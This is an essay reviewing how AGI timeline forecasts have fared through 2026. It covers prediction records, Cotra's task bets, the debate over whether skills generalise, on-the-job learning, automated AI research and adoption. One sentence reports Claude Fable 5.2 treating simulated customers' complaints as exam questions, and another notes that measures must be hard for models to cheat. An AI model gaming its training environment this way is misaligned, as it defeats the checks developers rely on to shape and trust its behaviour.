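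Amodei's early 2025 prediction that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months is harder to score. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that the head of Claude Code put the figure at Anthropic at "pretty much 100%" in January 2026, but Wiblin put it at 80% in July, and Google's was 75%. So the prediction was either a few months late at one company or still unmet. The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much of a job it can do, since people were still involved in 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes. In January Amodei predicted that AI would handle most software engineering from start to finish within six to 12 months, which is much closer to doing a job.

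In Taylor's collection, a prediction about the tasks AI could do in 2026 held up better than one about jobs. Julian Schrittwieser expected models to work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. By May, METR's 50% horizon was about 16 hours, although the 80% horizon was only about three. Emad Mostaque thought that by 2026 AI could probably do any job done through a screen better, faster and more cheaply than a person. With less than a month of 2026 left, neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra has met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

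A forecast that expects something too soon can still be right about the direction of progress. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, has graded 69 of its own one-year forecasts since 2018 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It found that the misses were more often about timing than direction. One forecast in Taylor's collection gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, which seems to have happened nine months after the deadline. However, radiologists are still at work years after the deadline in Hinton's forecast.

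### One forecaster, ten tasks

A panel's median forecast for a benchmark is hard to compare with Musk's view of AGI, because both the question and the forecaster differ. Ajeya Cotra's predictions for 2026 avoid this problem, because one person made them all at once. In January, Cotra gave an 80% chance that AI could do each of five tasks by the end of the year, and a 20% chance for each of five harder tasks. Cotra checked the predictions on 13 August in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models.

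| Kind of task | 80% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | *Pokémon*, as well as a ten-year-old: done | *Slay the Spire 2*, like a top player after 50 hours: not yet |
| Logistics | A child's birthday party for about 20: unclear | A wedding for 100 guests: far off |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film: close | A ten-minute film of festival standard: not yet |
| Designing games | A simple two-hour visual novel: probably | An excellent ten-hour text adventure: not yet |
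| Mathematics | The hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad: done | A paper for a top journal: the mathematics yes, the writing doubtful |

Cotra judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50% faster than expected, with mathematics far ahead and logistics roughly on track. The wedding task is the one in the table that most resembles a person's job, and Cotra thinks agents' poor reliability and judgment would hurt them badly on a project of that size. The list probably makes AI look more capable than it is, because Cotra chose tasks partly for being easy to specify.

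Neither Cotra nor Todd overestimated AI's effect on jobs. Todd expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now, and there have been none. Enthusiasts overestimated AI's test scores as well as its effect on jobs. One in Taylor's collection predicted a score of 75% on a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, but the best score Taylor found was 37.2%. The claim that forecasts of AI's effect on jobs were too high therefore rests mostly on people who expected too much of AI in everything. Careful forecasters underestimated AI on tasks with checkable answers and were roughly right about the rest.

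AI revenue, which measures usefulness outside tests, grew faster than careful forecasters expected. But a closely supervised tool can bring in a lot of revenue, so this growth doesn't show that AI systems can work without close supervision.

AI's progress at forecasting has also been a surprise. In autumn 2025 the statistician Nate Silver thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one to two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. Cowen's estimate was much closer. By July 2026 the institute thought AI agents had probably matched top human forecasters on its own benchmark, as Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports. In a separate contest that summer, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots, but Wilson (2026) found in *FutureEval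 Summer 2026 Results* that the margin was not statistically significant. Forecasting is skilled professional work, but forecasters are given fully written questions, and events supply the answers.

### Why the record is hard to read

Until AGI arrives, every predicted date that passes will have been too early. A prediction of 2025 has already failed, while a prediction of 2070 can't be proved wrong before then unless AGI arrives first. A string of failed predictions was therefore bound to exist whether AGI is two years away or fifty. Taylor points out a further bias, that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to be those who expect a lot from AI.

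The forecasts scored so far also cover a short period, all within one AI boom. In 2016, 352 experts predicted when AI would reach various milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found that their dates were too early for six milestones and too late for another six. Later forecasts repeatedly underestimated progress, which may be because few people foresaw that it would accelerate. If so, forecasts could start to overestimate progress if it slows.

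In Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report, one bad input outweighed several good ones. The report got spending and chip prices nearly right, according to a retrospective quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. But it assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and they improved by 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a 3.7-fold gain, and 200% a year to a 243-fold gain.

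### How much weight to move

Accuracy on one-year benchmark questions has so far been little help in judging whose long-run forecasts are right. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. People who predict the same scores for next year can still be decades apart on AGI if they disagree about how much those scores matter.

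For forecasts of test results, time horizons or revenue over the next year or two, the recent trend is a good starting point, and AI specialists deserve much more trust than superforecasters. Company leaders' dates for these are usable if the predicted wait is multiplied by up to three, but their dates for when AI will do whole jobs have not earned the same trust.

Shifting weight from superforecasters to the experts on the institute's panel would barely change the AGI forecast, since their medians are 2047 and 2050. The weight given to groups with much earlier dates matters more. Suppose a cautious group puts the chance of an AI colleague by 2033 at 10%, a bullish group puts it at 50%, and a reader gives the bullish group 20% of the weight. The combined chance is 18%. Giving the bullish group the full 2.5-to-1 advantage from the tournament would raise its weight to 38% and the combined chance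 to 25%. Since that advantage may not carry over, a weight of about 30% seems more reasonable, which gives 22%.

A more direct test is due in 2030. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by then that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%.

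## Why informed people still disagree by decades

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together the AI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027, and Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040. Patel had planned a debate, but he reports that they agreed on far more than expected (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI more competent than any human expert would arrive before 2029, Kokotajlo gave more than 50%, and neither thought this was a huge difference.

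A fairly small difference in probability can move a median forecast by many years. Suppose AI will overtake the experts between 2027 and 2030 if present methods are good enough, and otherwise will need a breakthrough that could come at any time in the following 40 years.

| Chance that present methods are enough | Median date |
|---|---|
| 60% | 2030 |
| 40% | 2037 |
| 20% | 2045 |

Two forecasters who agree on how long a breakthrough would take could still have median AGI dates 15 years apart if they disagree about whether AGI requires one.

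### What the main camps expect

Kokotajlo's group expects AI to take over AI research in 2027 and thinks it could do all office work soon afterwards. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That is a lower bar, because OpenAI's system would work under human supervision, while Kokotajlo's "superhuman" researcher would make human researchers unnecessary.

Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, recalls Dario Amodei of Anthropic saying in early 2025 that "a country of geniuses in a data centre" was quite likely within two to three years. Anthropic itself forecast powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at around 6%, and FutureSearch lists Amodei among those who moved their dates later during 2025. Dwarkesh Patel now predicts that by 2030 AI will be at least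 as good as the best human experts in every field, as quoted in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*.

Others spread their probability much more widely. Toby Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from about three years away to more than a century away. He thinks "we don't know" is a better summary than any single year. Wiblin said in January 2026 that fully automated AI research in 2027 would shock him. By July he found 2027 imaginable and 2028 plausible, though he still saw a very real chance of a slower path lasting until the mid-2030s.

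Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method for training chatbots and later led safety work at the US government's AI institute, has moved further. In March he wrote that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends. By November, according to Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence arriving within a year at about one in three if nobody slows development.

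A third camp thinks language models lack something essential. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says they represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He and Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, has long argued that training on text does not give a model an adequate understanding of the physical world. Gary Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning. These arguments are mainly about method and don't imply any particular date.

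Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton focus more on what happens outside the laboratory. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning one that people and institutions adapt to over time. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), from AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he makes an exception for a future discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself.

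### One milestone for everyone

Some of these people are forecasting different things. Mowshowitz points out that a "timeline" may end when a system gains a certain ability, when it changes the physical world, when people can no longer alter the outcome, or at one of several other events. FutureSearch tried to compare forecasters on a single definition, that AI can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people, but admitted that this fit some of their forecasts only loosely.

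The next table gives the chance that a similar milestone, AI that outperforms experts at almost all cognitive work, arrives before 2029. Some figures are minimums because the forecaster named an earlier deadline. Ord's figure assumes that his interval leaves a 10% chance on each side.

| Forecaster | Wording of the milestone | Forecast made | Chance before 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | More competent than any human expert | November 2026 | Over 50% |
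| Lifland and colleagues | Can automate all white-collar work | November 2026 | At least 35 to 65% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | November 2026 | At least about 33% |
| Erdil | More competent than any human expert | November 2026 | About 20% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Panel agrees that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals | April–May 2026 | Well below 20% |
| Ord | Transformative AI | July 2026 | A little under 10% |

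Part of the remaining spread comes from the forecasts' different assumptions, milestones and publication dates rather than from the technology. Christiano and Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Someone who gave the milestone a 50% chance by the end of 2028 on that assumption, but saw a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay it past then, would give it 35% overall. Ord's milestone is also harder to reach, because it requires AI that could take over the world and that at least doubles the pace of scientific progress. The last two forecasts came before METR's study of Anthropic.

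Kokotajlo and Erdil answered the same question in the same month, so their difference of at least 30 percentage points is mostly a disagreement about facts. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research falls between them on a related milestone, the full automation of AI research. He gives it a little under a 30% chance by the end of 2028, almost double his earlier estimate of 15%.

### Whether checkable skills carry over

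According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, AI companies' big research bet is that training models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of settings will teach them general habits, such as making progress on an open-ended project for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. The companies had reason to be hopeful, because when developers trained earlier models to follow instructions, the skill carried over to almost everything users asked for.

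In 2025, training models to reason did not seem to generalise in the same way. Wiblin says the new models were much better at maths, logic and coding, but still could not book a flight or organise an event that worked. A senior employee at an AI company told him this had lengthened their own timeline, because it seemed to rule out one route to very rapid progress. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* says that developers have put enormous effort into making this training generalise, without a huge payoff so far, and that more recent models still show "sub-intern level judgement" in many areas.

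Agents have improved greatly at office work, as the rapid rise in APEX-Agents scores suggests. But companies also train models on office tasks, so the improvement could come from direct practice. Similarly, Wiblin thought that if Claude Opus 4.5 turned out to be good at working independently, it would be because Anthropic had trained it to be.

Some kinds of work are harder to practise directly than others, even when the results are easy to check. Patel's example is operating a computer. A program can tell whether an agent has ordered the right item from a shop, yet progress has been slower than in coding. He argues that this is because a task also has to be "grindable", meaning that thousands of copies of an agent can practise it at once under identical conditions. Agents can practise this way on copies of a software project, but Amazon would detect and block bots practising on its checkout,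 and building imitations of Slack, Gmail and other services takes a lot of labour.

Patel lists other possible causes, including a shortage of good visual training data. This also looks more like a delay than a barrier, since the best score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, roughly tripled during 2025. The problem would be far worse for running a café because, as Ord points out, an AI learning by trial and error would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones.

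Simulations could replace some of this practice. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can write many maths problems and keep only those with verified answers, and that AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing in an artificial environment. But a simulated café is useful only if its customers behave like real ones. Claude Fable 5.2 treated simulated customers' complaints as exam questions, so a model can learn the wrong behaviour even from a detailed simulation.

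In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel now argues that an AI's skills may not have to carry over from one kind of work to another, because the methods for building AI do. Researchers designed the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, but it also proved good at predicting text and generating images. They developed reasoning models on school maths and simple coding. GPT-6 can't edit his videos, but it is better than GPT-3 at practically everything. On this view, an AI that is good only at AI research could discover the training method that produces a competent video editor or café manager. This is a plausible answer to the carry-over problem, but it depends entirely on whether AI can do AI research.

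AI companies could measure direct carry-over by training copies of one model on maths and code alone, each for a different length of time. People would then grade each copy's work on messy tasks without knowing which copy produced it. If the grades rose steadily with training, Kokotajlo's dates would look more likely. Wiblin suspects that the companies already know more about this than they publish.

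### Whether learning on the job is a separate obstacle

A model stores what it has learned in numerical weights across its network. Adjusting those weights to teach it something new can erase much of what it learned before. Researchers call this "catastrophic forgetting" and first observed it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. The human brain seems to avoid the problem by storing new memories quickly in one region, the hippocampus, and updating the rest of its knowledge gradually.

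Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case that models' inability to learn from feedback on the job would delay AGI. By June 2025 he had spent more than a hundred hours trying to use language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips for social media and help write essays. He wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that these were simple, self-contained language tasks, and that the experience made him expect AGI later. A human assistant who chose poor clips in the first week would improve with feedback, while the model would need the same corrections again. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed that this inability to learn was a major obstacle.

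Amodei said in August 2025 that the problem might be "not as difficult as it seems", and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026. But in September 2026, Forrester found that GPT-6 Astra still lost what it had learned when each run ended. With less than a month of the year left, Douglas's prediction looks likely to be wrong, at least for models the public can use.

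Other researchers think agents may not need to update their weights. People often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful. If a model could keep six months of work in its context window, it could look up everything it had experienced. At Aschenbrenner's estimate of how fast people think, six months of thought at work is about six million tokens, not counting anything the employee reads or hears. Developers have already made context windows much longer, so that size is easy to imagine.

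But a bigger context window would not be enough by itself, because models recall information less accurately as the text gets longer. Having a record of an experience is also different from having learned from it, since someone could read a salesperson's whole diary and still be bad at selling.

Supporters of scaling also accept that models need roughly a million times as much data as people do, but they reply that a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. That argument works for general skills such as accounting. It doesn't help much with learning to handle one firm's quarrelsome supplier or undocumented software, because there may be only a few examples to learn from.

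Sutton and Javed would expect neither more training nor better simulations to solve this. According to their "big world hypothesis", the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent has to keep revising its understanding as it goes. Yet Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", so someone could agree with his criticism of language models and still expect the missing ability within a few years.

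Patel still thinks models learn poorly on the job, but no longer expects this to hold AI back for long. Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement* quotes him as saying that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is "only a couple of years away", and possibly only months. He expects such AI to make very rapid progress on the abilities that today's models lack. His disagreement with the remaining sceptics is now also mostly about AI research.

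An employer could test how much an agent learns on the job by giving it a real post for six months. The agent and a new copy of the same model, given only the documents a newcomer receives, would then each do the same set of new tasks. If the experienced agent did hardly any better than the copy, while a person with six months in the post easily beat a new hire, longer memory would not be enough for agents to learn a job as people do.

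### Karpathy's change of mind

The programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents were "slop" and would take another decade to work properly. Two months later he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer" and compared the new agents to a powerful alien tool. Wiblin attributes the wider change of mood that December to Claude Opus 4.5.

Wiblin knows of no progress during those two months in on-the-job learning or the other abilities that sceptics had called essential. Developers had simply scaled up existing methods until the agents made few enough mistakes to be worth using. On a long task, a slight gain in accuracy at each step can turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds, which would feel like a revolution to a user.

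This is evidence against the view that agents can't be useful without learning on the job. It also shows that an expert who uses these systems every day can badly misjudge the next two months, which is a reason to distrust confident long timelines.

Karpathy's second comment is weaker evidence about whole jobs, because it was about programming. Programming suits automatic training better than almost any other work, and a programmer normally chooses the agent's task and checks the result. A year and several generations of models later, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee, so agents can transform a profession without being able to learn a job in it.

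### How much skill AI research requires

Automating AI research takes more than great coding. Wiblin asks whether AI would also need the insight of a star researcher such as Sutskever, or whether enough copies working fast enough could do it with only moderate ability at some parts of the job. He did not know a year ago and says he has no better idea now.

Patel thinks AI research is unusually easy to check. Progress in the first stage of training can be measured automatically by how well a model predicts text it has never seen. Other possible measures include how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game and how quickly one trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. If AI research is that easy to check, AI could improve at it as quickly as it has at mathematics. Patel says, in a passage quoted by Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence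 explosion?*, that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and that in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, also compare AI research to mathematics. Christiano expects much faster progress within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research.

Cindy Wu objected on X that Patel had skipped the hard part, which Wu considers most of the work of building AGI. Somebody has to turn a vague aim into a measure that a model can't cheat, and then find the data to train on. Patel replied with a study that he and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, did of training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering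 and better synthetic text, which don't require AI researchers to be experts in any other field.

That answer is good for the first stage of training but only partial for messy work. The study used public collections of text. But companies such as Mercor hire bankers and lawyers to write and grade professional tasks, which suggests that AI researchers can't supply all the knowledge themselves.

Patel's point about grindable tasks also counts against his comparison with mathematics. A model can attempt a proof thousands of times at little cost, but not even the richest company can train its largest model thousands of times to compare ideas. AI researchers therefore test ideas on small models and judge which will still work on large ones. Patel's timeline is reasonable if that judgment is easy to learn from small experiments, but people will remain necessary for longer if it takes years of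 seeing promising ideas fail at full scale.

So far the evidence supports the slower view. OpenAI's staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind its latest models, and METR's researchers found none of the models' proposed evaluations useful. But AI's record in mathematics looked similar not long before it began solving famous problems. A company could test this by giving a team of people and a team of AI agents the same computing budget, then comparing how much each improves a full-sized model.

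### Whether automated research would run away

Even if AI replaced human researchers, the supply of computing power for experiments could still limit progress. Wiblin thinks that if Anthropic replaced its whole staff with AI, its research might only double in speed. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August 2026, the computing power allocated to them fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of what this freed, as one would expect if computing power is scarce.

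Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also conclude that new ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. METR's later study of Anthropic suggests that AI already provides a large speed-up, but even a large speed-up may not sustain itself.

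*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) highlights how long each round of improvement takes. Suppose the first round takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the last. The later rounds would take six months in total, so in theory an unlimited number of rounds would fit into one year. But if training and testing a new model always takes at least a month, progress could still be extraordinarily fast but not infinite, with four rounds in the first year and 12 in each year after that.

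These objections are much stronger against superintelligence in 2027 than against an AI colleague in the early 2030s. If automated research merely doubled the pace, ten years of progress would take five. Only forecasts that compress many years of progress into one need the feedback to keep strengthening.

### How long adoption takes

In 2025 Patel said that models were becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines had predicted, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines had predicted. He thought big companies had not rebuilt their work around AI because it was hard to get ordinary human-like labour out of the models, not because managers were old-fashioned. If that is right, companies could adopt AI rapidly once models gain the missing abilities, and Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker would need little more than an account and a manager.

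Narayanan gives more weight to everything else that determines whether an organisation can use a system. He expects jobs to change radically rather than vanish when a laboratory reaches some milestone. Even a reliable agent can't decide who is liable for its mistakes or which of its actions need a manager's approval. A company has to settle these questions before it can hand a job over to an agent, and in regulated professions it may have to wait for the law to change.

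Ord thinks inexperience could also cause delay. A new superintelligent system would be like a brilliant graduate, with more ability than anyone else in the company but no experience of its culture, customers or past crises. Copies of the system could share what they learn, but none of them can gain experience of a recession that hasn't happened yet. Ord thinks reaching senior level could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. This delay matters much less for junior posts, where employers already hire people without experience.

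Someone might think that AI could do most office jobs by 2030, but that employers will take another 15 years to hand them over. That person would answer 2030 if asked when AI will be able to do the jobs, and 2045 if asked when it will actually be doing them. The first answer would put them close to Patel, and the second would make them look like a sceptic.

The speed of adoption is easier to study than most of these questions because firms are adopting agents now. Researchers could give the same agent to many similar firms, randomly assigning half to reorganise their work around it and half to treat it as an ordinary new hire. If both groups gained equally, that would support Aschenbrenner's view. If only the firms that reorganised benefited, an AI colleague could exist for years before most offices had one.
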